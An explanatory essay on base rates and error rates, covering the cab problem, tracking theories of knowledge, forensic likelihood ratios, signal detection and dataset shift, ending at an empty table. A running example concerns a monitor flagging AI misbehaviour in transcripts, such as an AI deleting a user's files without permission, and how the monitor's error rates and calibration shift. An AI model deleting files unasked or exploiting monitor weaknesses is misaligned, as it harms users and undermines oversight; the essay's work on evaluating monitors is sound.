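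When experiments can be ranked by how informative they are, the ranking can settle a practical question without any prior probability. In Blackwell's example, the frequencies of two characteristics are known; for example, 5% of people carry a gene and 30% have a disease. A researcher wants to know whether the two are independent or linked to a specified degree, and may sample carriers, non-carriers, sick people or healthy people. Sampling carriers, the rarest group, is the most informative choice however likely the link seemed beforehand, and sampling non-carriers is the least informative. Neither sampling sick people nor sampling healthy people is better than the other for every purpose.

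A detector that gives a score instead of a plain alarm needs a whole curve of error rates, called an ROC curve. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) proves that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the first detector is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) notes that the best possible curve carries the same information as the distribution of posterior probabilities starting from even odds. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) extends Blackwell's order by considering people who don't know the base rate but can learn about it from repeated observations. The new order keeps all of Blackwell's rankings and also ranks some pairs that his does not.

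### What does it mean to call a witness reliable?

Some philosophers deny that a witness's reliability is a rate given the true state. They argue this about the cab problem, in which 15% of the cabs are blue and the witness is right 80% of the time about each colour. Bayes' theorem then gives only a 41% chance that a cab he calls blue is blue.

L. Jonathan Cohen attacked this answer in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981. According to Levin (1999), in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem*, Cohen's diagnosis is hard to determine. Cohen sometimes seems to argue that the standard analysis confuses a causal tendency in one person or thing with a long-run frequency in a population. At other times he seems to object that it uses too broad a reference class, or neglects the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that nothing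 distinguishes.

The complaints about reference classes and indifference are objections to the 15% base rate, and neither changes what the witness's 80% accuracy measures. Blue cabs' share of the city's cabs may differ from their share on that street at that hour. A juror with no reason to expect either colour would start from even odds, and the witness's likelihood ratio of 4 would then give an 80% probability that the cab was blue, the answer most people choose.

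Levin disputes what the 80% means. He argues that when people say a witness is right 80% of the time about a cab being blue, they normally mean P(blue | says "blue") = 0.80. On that reading, the problem already gives the answer. He thinks psychologists who get 41% have mistaken the figure for P(says "blue" | blue) and then accused the public of irrationality.

He has a point about ordinary speech. Someone who asks how often a friend's restaurant tips are right usually wants to know how many of the recommended restaurants are good, not how many good ones the friend fails to mention. But this reading doesn't fit the cab problem. If 80% of the witness's "blue" reports and 80% of his "green" reports were true, then 80% of the cabs he called blue and 20% of the cabs he called green would be blue. At least 20% of all the cabs would then have to be blue, but in the problem only 15% are, so no witness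 could have that record on the city's cabs.

Levin could apply the 80% to "blue" reports only. That is possible, but it requires a likelihood ratio of about 23 instead of 4. To reach that ratio, a witness who recognised 80% of blue cabs could mistake only 3.5% of green cabs for blue, but the witness in the problem mistakes 20%.

Levin also says that a witness's reliability should not depend on the base rate. This is a good requirement, and P(says "blue" | blue) meets it, but P(blue | says "blue") does not. He rejects the 41% because it changes with the share of blue cabs, yet the 41% is a value of P(blue | says "blue"), which he wants to call reliability.

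To show that the Bayesian treatment leads to absurdity, Levin imagines a marksman who hits the bullseye 55% of the time, in a regiment whose average is 20%. He supposes that a Bayesian would take the 55% as the probability that the marksman was the shooter, given a bullseye. He adds that the marksman was the shooter in 45% of the misses. Bayes' theorem then gives the marksman a 23% chance of hitting with his next shot, which would rise if the rest of the regiment improved.

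Sherry replied in 2005 that no Bayesian would read the 55% that way. The marksman's share of the regiment's bullseyes is different from his hit rate and depends on how much of the shooting he does. Levin's figures describe a poor shot who fires 47% of the rounds and hits with 23% of them. If he instead fires a tenth of the rounds and hits with 55% of them, he scores 27.5% of the regiment's bullseyes and accounts for 5.6% of its misses, and Bayes' theorem gives back his 55% hit rate. If the others improve until the regiment hits with 40% of its rounds, his share of the bullseyes falls by half, but Bayes' theorem still gives 55%.

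Sherry compares the witness to a marksman who shoots sometimes from 25 yards and sometimes from 50. A fair test measures the marksman's hit rate at each distance. The court tests the witness in the same way, by showing him cabs whose colour it knows and counting how often he names each colour correctly. On the night of the accident, however, only the culprit knew whether the cab was blue or green, as if the marksman had fired from an unknown distance. The jury has to judge how likely each colour was before it can decide how far to trust the witness's report.

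Sherry therefore distinguishes two senses of "reliable". The court measures how reliable the *witness* is at recognising each colour, while the jury wants to know how reliable this piece of *testimony* is. This distinction also answers Levin's complaint that a witness who is equally good at recognising both colours should be equally likely to be right whichever he reports. The witness is equally good at both, but his report of a green cab is more credible (96%, against 41% for a blue one) because green cabs are more common.

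Levin accepts Bayes' theorem for a different example, in which a doctor knows how often people with and without clogged arteries feel fatigue and wants to know how likely a fatigued person is to have clogged arteries. He says the trustworthiness of the sign is unknown in that example. Sherry replies that the cab problem is just like this, and it is hard to see a difference. But Sherry agrees with Levin that the experiment has no clear implications for how well people reason, because Bayes' theorem doesn't require a juror to use the 15% as the prior.

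Separating the senses Sherry distinguishes also makes it easier to see how the cab witness with only five test results could lose credibility and still be persuasive. McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a second, independent witness who agrees can restore the credibility the first one lost.

### A puzzle that needed correcting

The mathematics magazine Plus published its own taxi puzzle with this ambiguity. In the town of Carborough, 85% of taxis are blue, and a witness to a crime says that the taxi involved was blue. *Yet more taxis!* (Plus, 1998) reprints the puzzle's original wording, which was that witnesses are "correct 80% of the time when making such statements". How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

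Plus' *Solution to the taxi problem revisited* (1998) takes the 80% as the probability that the witness says "blue" if the taxi is blue. It also assumes that he calls 20% of the other taxis "blue". With 85% of taxis blue, the probability that the taxi is blue if he says "blue" is 0.68 / 0.71, or 96%.

Taken literally, though, the original wording suggests Levin's direction, in which 80% of the witnesses' statements that a taxi is blue are true. The answer would then be 80%, with no need for Bayes' theorem. The puzzle would also be odd, because the taxi had an 85% chance of being blue before anyone spoke, so the witness's statement would be slight evidence *against* a blue taxi, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. To have such a record in Carborough, witnesses would have to say "blue" at a higher rate for taxis of other colours than for blue ones.

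A reader, Steve Kallenborn, alerted the magazine to an error, and the new wording says that 20% of witnesses "faced with a blue taxi" name some other colour. That settles the direction. But Plus gave a different reason for the change, which was that the original didn't explain what a wrong answer would be if there were more than two colours. (The correction contains a slip of its own, since it speaks of a witness being *wrong* 80% of the time.)

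In the revised puzzle, several firms, each with its own colour, share the other 15% of taxis equally, and a mistaken witness picks a wrong colour at random. Plus' *Solution to "Yet more taxis!"* (1998) also considers a witness who names one of the rarer colours. With a single rival firm, whose taxis are green, a report of a green taxi is right 41% of the time. As the number of firms grows, that figure falls towards 37.5%, and Plus concludes that more firms weaken the evidence.

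In fact the evidence gets much stronger, as it did when the cab witness had 20 colours to choose from. With one rival firm, the report has a likelihood ratio of 4. With 15 rival firms, each has 1% of the taxis, and a report of a green taxi raises the probability that it was green from 1% to about 38%. A witness who sees a taxi of another colour calls it green only 1.3% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 60. The final probability is slightly lower than with one rival firm because green taxis are so rare. Plus judged the evidence by the final probability, and so attributed the effect of the base rate to the witness.

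### Do beliefs track the truth?

Philosophers who study knowledge also have to choose whether to start from the belief or from the fact. Most agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge even if it is true, and they look for a connection between the belief and the fact that would rule out luck. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief must "track" the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as two conditions, that the person would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. Both conditions start from the state of the world and specify what the person would believe, just as a detector's error rates start from the true state and describe what the detector would report.

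Other philosophers start from the belief. For Alvin Goldman, a belief has good standing if it comes from a reliable process. Such a process is sometimes described as one that produces a high ratio of true to false beliefs, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. That ratio corresponds to precision. The safety theory, defended by Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson, also starts from the belief. In the version given in *Reliabilism and Defeat*, a belief is knowledge if the person could not easily have believed something false on a similar basis.

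Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and knows only the odds may believe that the ticket has lost. Such beliefs are true 99.99% of the time, so they do very well on Goldman's ratio. But they don't track the truth, because the holder of the winning ticket also believes that it has lost, just as the monitor that never alarms gives no alarm even when there is something to detect.

A traveller who can't tell a real barn from a painted façade is a harder case. Nearly everything he takes for a barn in ordinary countryside is real, but in a district full of façades most of it is fake. His eyesight is the same in both places, and every façade fools him. Many philosophers still want to say that when he looks at a real barn, he knows it is one in ordinary countryside but not among the façades. If they are right, knowledge depends partly on the surroundings, and error rates given the true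 state can't fully account for it.

Sherrilyn Roush's version of tracking restates Nozick's conditions as probabilities. As *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge* presents it, a true belief counts as knowledge if P(does not believe | false) and P(believes | true) are both high enough. These are a detector's true negative rate and true positive rate. Philosophers call the condition about false claims "sensitivity", though it corresponds to what doctors call specificity. They use "adherence" for the condition about true claims, which corresponds to the doctors' sensitivity.

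Nozick's own conditions are counterfactuals, not probabilities. "If this transcript were harmless, the monitor would not have raised an alarm" is a claim about what would have happened in the harmless situation most similar to the real one. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm because an AI system deleted a user's files without permission. In the most similar harmless case, the system deletes the same files at the user's request. The monitor might well raise an alarm there too, which would make the counterfactual false. Its false positive rate could still be 1%, because that rate is an average over all harmless transcripts.

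By using conditional probabilities, Roush avoids having to decide which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, but she faces a technical problem. Statistical hypotheses, such as the claim that a coin's chance of heads is exactly one half, often have a prior probability of zero, so the usual formula for a probability conditional on them would require dividing by zero. Blackwell's experiments avoid this problem because he takes the distribution of outcomes in each state as given instead of deriving it from a joint distribution. Similarly, a laboratory can estimate the true positive rate by contaminating 1,000 samples on purpose and counting the alarms, without knowing how common contamination is.

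There is also disagreement about whether tracking explains knowledge at all. Nozick's theory awkwardly implies that people may know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's book of the same name, describes her attempt to fix this and other alleged defects. She also counts whatever follows from tracked beliefs as knowledge. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, objects that this makes knowledge much too easy, and suggests that her approach might work better as a theory of evidence. This fits the arithmetic, since the two rates determine how strongly a belief or an alarm supports a claim. Whether the claim is probable enough to accept also depends on the base rate.

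### Why courts ask experts for likelihood ratios

A forensic scientist who compares a blood stain with a suspect's blood can estimate how probable a match is if the suspect left the stain, and how probable it is if someone else left it. The probability that the suspect left the stain also depends on the alibi, the motive and how many other people could have been there. Judging that evidence is the court's job, so the scientist reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court.

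Suppose the suspect's blood would certainly match if the stain were his, and the blood of one other person in 10,000 would also match. The likelihood ratio is 10,000. If the stain could have come from any of 200,000 people in a city, and no other evidence points to the suspect, about 20 other people would also match, and the probability that the stain is his is only about 5%. With the same laboratory result, the probability is 99.8% if other evidence shows that one of 20 people in a locked building left the stain, and each was equally likely to have done so.

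In either case, an expert who said there was a 99.99% chance that the suspect left the stain would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy. The expert would be treating the one in 10,000 chance that another person's blood would match as the chance that the stain came from another person.

An expert who estimated the prior instead would cause other problems. Two experts with the same laboratory result could give the court very different probabilities because the police had told them different things about the suspect. The jury might also count the same evidence twice, for example by raising the expert's probability because of a weak alibi that the expert had already taken into account.

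Likelihood ratios also show why courts are uneasy about some statistics. *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics* discusses whether a single base rate, such as the frequency of wrongdoers in a group the defendant belongs to, can be enough to convict someone or hold them liable. The paper accepts that several base rates and conditional probabilities together can be strong evidence of what caused what. But if 85% of a city's cabs are green, that figure is the same whichever company's cab had the accident, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about this particular cab is 1. It is still a sensible starting point for the prior odds. The witness's report that the cab was green has a likelihood ratio of 4, because he says "green" four times as often when the cab is green as when it is not.

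The expert still has to specify who else might have left the stain. If the alternative is a stranger, the chance of a match may be one in 10,000. If the alternative is the suspect's brother, a match is much more likely because relatives share genes, so the same laboratory result has a much smaller likelihood ratio.

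## When do the error rates themselves change?

The 41% answer to the cab problem assumes that the witness had the same error rates on the night of the accident as in the court's test. In 1983 Michael Birnbaum used signal detection theory to show that this assumption could be wrong even if the witness's eyesight stayed the same, because the witness might become more or less willing to say "blue". Depending on how willing he is, the probability that a cab he calls blue really is blue can be 28%, 41%, 58% or 82%.

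Signal detection theory treats what the witness sees as a single number, such as how blue the cab looked. Blue cabs give higher numbers on average than green ones, but the two ranges overlap because the light varies. The witness says "blue" whenever the number is above his threshold. In the simplest version, the numbers for each colour follow a normal curve, and both curves have the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the witness can tell the colours apart, wherever he puts his threshold.

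Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a paper on how language models decide whether to act, give the usual formulas for working out both quantities from a pair of error rates:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold. A witness with a positive c is reluctant to say "blue". In the court's test the witness had rates of 0.80 and 0.20, so his d′ was 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and his c was 0.

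The next table gives the error rates that lead to each of the four answers when d′ stays at 1.68 and 15% of cabs are blue.

| Criterion | Says "blue" for a blue cab | Says "blue" for a green cab | Likelihood ratio of "blue" | Probability that the cab is blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 93% | 42% | 2.2 | 28% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 7.7% | 7.8 | 58% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 1.0% | 26 | 82% |

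In the first row, the witness says "blue" on slight evidence, perhaps because he knows the police are looking for a blue cab. Of 100 cabs in the city, he would call 50 blue, of which 14 are blue and 36 are green. The second row shows his results in the court's test. In the third, he says "blue" for about 16 cabs in 100, which is close to the actual number of blue cabs. A witness who tried to say "blue" and "green" about as often as each colour appeared would end up near this threshold. In the last row, he says "blue" only when he is almost sure. He misses about three-quarters of the blue cabs but mistakes only one green cab in 100 for a blue one.

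Suppose the witness wants to be right as often as possible. If half the cabs in the court's test are blue, his best threshold is the midpoint, where he recognises 80% of blue cabs and calls 20% of green cabs blue. On the city's streets he should need more evidence before saying "blue", because a cab that could be either colour is probably green. His best threshold there is the point where the curve for blue cabs is 85/15, or 5.7, times as high as the curve for green ones. He would then recognise 43% of blue cabs, call 3% of green cabs blue, and identify 89% of all cabs correctly instead of 80%. When he said "blue", the cab would be blue 71% of the time. A jury that used the rates from the court's test would put that probability at 41% and give his testimony too little weight.

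Bayes' theorem is correct in all of these cases, provided that the jury uses the error rates that applied that night. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) complains more generally that researchers apply the theorem without checking whether its assumptions hold, and then blame people for errors.

### Do language models move their thresholds?

A blood test or classifier with a fixed cut-off can't adjust to the base rate. But some monitors are language models that read instructions along with the transcript, and those instructions might change how readily the monitor raises an alarm.

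In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with six openly available language models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In some prompts, Laubrock told them that 20% of the texts in the study were AI-generated, and in others that 80% were. He compared the two kinds of prompt in 72 combinations of model, training stage, text collection and order of the answer options.

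The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of the 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it didn't move, because the model gave the same answer for nearly every text whichever figure it was given. Changes in d′ were small, 0.14 on average, and had no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons without such uniform answers, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. These models therefore behaved much like Birnbaum's witness.

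But the shift was often too small or too large. Raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so it should multiply the odds of "AI" for every text by 16. Before post-training, the models multiplied the odds by 1.2 to 4.1. After post-training, five of the six multiplied them by between 39 and about 56,000. Giving the human share first in the sentence reduced the factor for one post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, from about 42,000 to about 270.

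The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, and a good monitor may not react so strongly. These models were poor at the task, and many of their judgments were near or below chance. Post-training also made their odds more extreme in general, so part of the larger reaction was not specific to the base rate.

The stated base rate mattered much less in a different task. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had language models decide which studies belonged in five research reviews. Telling the models the share of relevant studies had a limited influence on their decisions. Giving them the studies in batches instead of one at a time had more effect, and that effect varied with how common relevant studies were. The error rates of a monitor that reads many transcripts in one prompt could therefore change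 with the base rate, even if nobody tells it the rate.

Past verdicts in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers showed a model earlier cases before asking it to approve or deny a new one. Changing only the verdicts on the earlier cases moved the approval rate for borderline new cases by 40.8 to 46.3 percentage points, but the effect on clearer cases was small. A shift in threshold would produce this pattern, since it changes the verdict only on cases between the old threshold and the new one.

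Replacing one model with another can also move the threshold. Dong and colleagues asked 44 models whether using a tool was wise, such as running a humidifier in a dry room. They scored the evidence from −3 to 3, with the correct boundary at 0. One release of Mistral-Small-24B switched from "no" to "yes" at 2.18, so it was too reluctant to say yes, while another release of the same size switched at −1.10, so it was too ready to. The questions were about tools, not misbehaviour, but a developer who upgrades the model inside a monitor has good reason to measure its error rates again.

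*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that longer records of how an AI system did its work make a reviewer more likely to reject the work, even when it is correct, but not necessarily worse at telling good work from bad. If so, a monitor could raise more false alarms on long transcripts than on short ones.

Some changes affect discrimination as well as the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested in 168,000 trials with three language models whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changes only the criterion. Raising the temperature moved the criterion and improved discrimination. The two curves also had unequal spreads, so the formulas for d′ and c given above are only approximate for such models.

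### Easier and harder cases

Even a detector with a fixed threshold can have different error rates in different places. The true positive rate is an average over all cases in which the thing is present, and some of those cases are easier to detect than others.

Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 98% of blatant misbehaviour and 58% of subtle misbehaviour. If four-fifths of the misbehaviour in the developer's test was blatant, the monitor caught 90% overall. At a company where only one-fifth is blatant, it would catch 66%, even though its rate for each kind is the same. The false positive rate likewise depends on the mix of harmless transcripts. If the monitor tends to flag file deletions, it will raise more false alarms at a company whose users often ask an AI system to delete things.

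Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Doctors mostly need tests for people who are neither plainly ill nor plainly well. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can look better than it is if investigators try it on people at those two extremes instead.

When the condition is a matter of degree, the mix of cases and the base rate tend to change together. Doctors diagnose diabetes when blood sugar is above a certain limit, and a quick test will make most of its mistakes near that limit. The next table uses invented figures for such a test in two populations.

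| Blood sugar | Chance of a positive test | Share of people at a public screening | Share of patients at a specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the limit | 2% | 80% | 30% |
| Just below | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Just above | 70% | 6% | 15% |
| Well above | 98% | 4% | 35% |

The base rate is 10% at the screening and 50% at the clinic. The true positive rate rises from 81% to 90%, because more of the diabetics at the clinic are well above the limit. The false positive rate also rises, from 5% to 13%, because more of the people without diabetes are only just below it. A doctor at the clinic who used the error rates from the screening and changed only the base rate would calculate a precision of 94%, when it is actually 87%.

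### What happens with real medical tests?

A reanalysis published in 2013 covered 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each about a different medical test. The researchers checked whether a test's sensitivity and specificity varied with the base rate from one study to the next. They left out case-control studies, because the investigators in those studies choose the base rate themselves. In 8 of the 23 meta-analyses, sensitivity, specificity or both varied with the base rate by more than chance would explain. Specificity tended to be lower where the condition was more common, but sensitivity had no consistent trend.

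For a given test, the estimated change in either error rate between the lowest and highest base rates ranged from 0 to 40 percentage points. One of the largest changes was for a CT scan that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Its estimated sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 97% where 25% of patients had a clot, compared with 98% and 58% where 82% had one. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from about 25 to about 2.

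Such a difference can affect treatment. Suppose 30% of a doctor's patients have a clot. The likelihood ratio estimated for that base rate is 18, so a positive scan means an 89% chance of a clot. If the doctor instead used the ratio of 6.2 from a hospital where 57% of patients had a clot, the doctor would calculate a 73% chance.

A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews. The researchers sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by base rate. In the group with the highest base rates, the odds that a test detected a real case were 1.47 times those in the lowest group. The odds that it correctly ruled out the condition in a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85%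 and a specificity of about 81% in the highest. The likelihood ratio of a positive result would fall from 8 to about 4.5.

So the error rates change, moderately on average and a lot for some tests. But a test examines one patient at a time, so something else must affect both the base rate and the error rates. Specialist clinics see more sick people and also different kinds of sick and healthy people, as in the diabetes example. Radiologists who expect to find clots may lower their thresholds, as Birnbaum's witness could.

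Some of the change may come from how researchers measure the rates. Every study takes the true state from a reference standard, which makes mistakes too. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the effect of comparing a perfect detector with labels from a language model that wrongly marks 10% of healthy patients as diseased. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the language model labels 190 as diseased, 90 of them wrongly. The detector flags only the 100, so its apparent sensitivity is 53%. If 90% of patients have the disease and the language model misses a tenth of them, the detector's apparent specificity falls to 53%. These labelling errors lower measured sensitivity at low base rates and measured specificity at high ones, the pattern the 2023 analysis found.

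### Should doctors use these rates at all?

Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, argues that doctors would be better off without sensitivity and specificity, even if the two rates never changed. To make a decision, people need the probability of what they don't know given what they do know. A doctor knows the test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, but sensitivity and specificity give the probability of a test result given whether the patient is ill. Harrell compares this to a baseball announcer giving the chance that a batter is left-handed given that he got a hit. The fans already know which hand he uses and want to know how likely he is to get a hit given that.

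Harrell's alternative is to follow a cohort of patients who have the test and later get a diagnosis, and count how many of those who test positive turn out to be ill. For the monitor, that means dividing the 900 correct alarms by all 10,890 alarms. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer with more steps. It multiplies the base rate, 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, by the true positive rate, 900 divided by 1,000, so the 1,000 cancels out.

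A cohort also allows a better model than a two-by-two table. A researcher can use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the chance of disease from the patient's age, sex and exact test result (17.35, say, rather than just "positive"). Harrell also dislikes cut-offs because they hide the doubtful cases and because the right cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the patient.

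Harrell also argues that sensitivity and specificity are biased when some patients never get a final diagnosis, unless researchers correct the rates. Younger women with a negative test, for instance, may be spared the painful procedure that would show whether they have the disease. The usual corrections cancel out when researchers put the corrected rates into Bayes' theorem to get the probability of disease. A model that estimates this probability from age, sex and the test result doesn't need the corrections.

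In the discussion below the post, Clyde Schechter replied that doctors may use the same test to screen people without symptoms, few of whom are ill, and to confirm a diagnosis in people who probably are. He argued that sensitivity and specificity are much the same in both settings, because they usually depend on the physics and chemistry of the test. Doctors need to know this to understand why a positive result means much more when confirming a diagnosis than when screening. Steve Pitts similarly wrote that a test's properties are more constant than the probability that a particular patient is ill. Harrell warned Pitts not to assume that the two rates are "quite that constant".

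The prevalence studies support that warning. But the probability of disease after a positive test also varies, so Harrell's method needs a new cohort for each population, or a reason to think an old one still applies. A large hospital can collect such data, but a company that has just installed a monitor and has never checked its own transcripts for misbehaviour has to rely on the developer's data.

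Harrell's own advice on case-control studies, such as the Folin-Wu study, also relies on stable error rates. He accepts such data for a regression model if the researcher corrects the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. This correction multiplies everyone's odds of disease by the same factor. It gives the right answer if P(evidence | state) is the same in the study as elsewhere, meaning that sick people in the study have the same distribution of test results as sick people elsewhere, and likewise for healthy people.

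### When symptoms decide who gets examined

P(state | evidence) is sometimes more stable than P(evidence | state). The statistician Dawid argued in 1976 that medical statistics concentrated too much on how often each disease produces each symptom. Dawid thought it should mainly study "diagnostic distributions", the probabilities of diseases given symptoms, partly because under reasonable conditions they need no correction for how patients were selected.

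For example, suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a certain disease. A local doctor sends everyone with a fever to hospital, along with one in ten people without a fever.

| | Whole town | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with fever | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, without fever | 20 | 2 |
| Not ill, with fever | 990 | 990 |
| Not ill, without fever | 8,910 | 891 |

A researcher at the hospital would find that 98% of people with the disease have a fever, compared with 80% in the town. The false positive rate would be 53% instead of 10%. But in both places, 7.5% of people with a fever and 0.2% of people without one have the disease. These percentages are the same because the doctor looked only at fever when deciding whom to send, so the sick and the healthy were equally likely to be sent if they had a fever, and equally likely if they didn't.

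The base rate is 1% in the town and 4.2% at the hospital. Selecting patients by symptoms is therefore another way to produce the pattern in the 2023 analysis, where a higher base rate came with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. If the doctor had instead selected patients by diagnosis, as investigators do in a case-control study, this would have left the error rates unchanged but altered the diagnostic probabilities.

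### What produces the evidence?

Harrell asks whether anyone teaches doctors to compute the probability that a patient with a disease is male. If not, he asks, "Why is a test different from the patient's sex?" One answer is that a disease can cause a positive test but not the patient's sex.

Researchers in machine learning have used this distinction to work out which probabilities are likely to stay the same. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) uses the example of handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page. The process that turns intentions into marks doesn't depend on how often people write sevens, so P(marks | intended digit) can stay the same when sevens become more common. P(intended digit | marks) will change, because an ambiguous mark is then more likely to be a 7.

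A change in the base rate alone is called label shift or base-rate shift. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of pneumonia in the flu season. Pneumonia suddenly becomes more common, so a patient with its symptoms is more likely to have it. The way pneumonia produces symptoms hardly changes, so a doctor can keep the symptom rates and update the base rate.

In covariate shift, the opposite case, the evidence becomes more or less common while P(state | evidence) stays the same. This is plausible when the evidence is a cause of the state. For example, two towns might differ only in how many people smoke, while in both towns 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer (these figures are invented).

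| | 20% of people smoke | 50% of people smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who get lung cancer | 10% | 10% |
| Non-smokers who get lung cancer | 1% | 1% |
| Base rate of lung cancer | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| People with lung cancer who smoke | 71% | 91% |
| People without lung cancer who smoke | 19% | 48% |

Someone who treated smoking as a test for lung cancer would find a sensitivity of 71% in the first town and 91% in the second, and the false positive rate would more than double. They could apply one town's lung cancer risks for smokers and non-smokers to the other town, but not its sensitivity or false positive rate.

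Many diagnoses use both causes and symptoms as evidence. *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift* (2022) describes a chain in which genes and living conditions lead to an illness, and the illness leads to coughing and fever. If the causes affect the symptoms only through the illness, a doctor can take the prior odds from the causes and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the symptoms. For example, a positive lung scan with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise a smoker's chance of cancer from 10% to 47%, and a non-smoker's from 1% to 7.5%. Harrell's approach gives the prior odds, and the test's error rates give the likelihood ratio. If smoking scars the lungs in a way that causes false alarms, the doctor needs a separate likelihood ratio for smokers, which a regression on cohort data could estimate.

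The distinction matters less if the evidence settles the true state with certainty, since both kinds of stability can then hold at once, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Otherwise, causal direction is a useful guide but not a guarantee. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives an example in which the chance of disease rises to 50% among older people and is 10% among younger ones, while the base rate for the whole population doesn't change. Age is not an effect of the disease, but P(disease | age) still changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that P(image | tumour) can also change, because tumours can look different from one scanner or group of patients to another.

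In the worst case, neither probability stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this concept shift. It can happen when doctors change the definition of a disease, so that some patients who counted as healthy now count as ill even though their test results haven't changed.

A monitor that looks for the traces misbehaviour leaves in a transcript relies on effects, as a doctor does when reading symptoms. If the AI systems at a second company misbehave in similar ways, the monitor's error rates are more likely to hold there than its precision is. A monitor that raised alarms based on the kind of task a user had set would be relying on a possible cause of misbehaviour, like the researcher who used smoking as a test. Its true and false positive rates could then change whenever the mix of tasks did, even if each task was as risky as before.

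## What does a new base rate do to a calibrated score?

Many detectors give each case a probability instead of just raising an alarm or not. A monitor might score a transcript 0.9, meaning there is a 90% chance that the transcript contains misbehaviour. The monitor is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the transcripts scored 0.9 contain misbehaviour.

To measure calibration, a developer takes cases whose true state is known, sorts them into bins by score, and counts how often what the detector looks for is present in each bin. Suppose a monitor has only three possible scores, and the developer tests it on 1,000 transcripts, half of which contain misbehaviour (the figures are invented).

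| Score | Misbehaviour present | Misbehaviour absent | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 360 | 10% |

This monitor is perfectly calibrated. A company then runs it on 1,000 transcripts of its own, only 200 of which contain misbehaviour. The transcripts are otherwise of the same kind, so 72% of the bad ones and 8% of the harmless ones still score 0.9.

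| Score | Misbehaviour present | Misbehaviour absent | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 576 | 2.7% |

Every score is now too high because it estimates P(present | evidence) at the developer's base rate. Precision depends on the base rate too. A common summary of calibration is the average gap between the score and the share present in each bin, weighted by the bin's number of cases. That gap was zero in the developer's test and is about 15 percentage points at the company, although the monitor hasn't changed.

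A calibrated score is also not necessarily useful. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that a method can put everybody in a single bin and give them all the base rate as their score. That score is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another.

### Correcting the score

If the company knows its own base rate, it can correct the scores without retraining the monitor. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that correspond to a calibrated score are the developer's prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the transcript:

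score's odds = old prior odds × likelihood ratio

The company wants the same likelihood ratio combined with its own prior odds:

correct odds = new prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio, which the company doesn't know:

correct odds = score's odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The developer's prior odds were 1 to 1 and the company's are 1 to 4, so the correct odds are 9 to 4, or 69%, as in the table.

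The correction can be large when misbehaviour is rare. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If the developer calibrated it on an even mix and the company's base rate is 1 in 1,000, the correct odds are 99 to 999, which is a probability of 0.09.

| Score on an even mix | Base rate 1 in 10 | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
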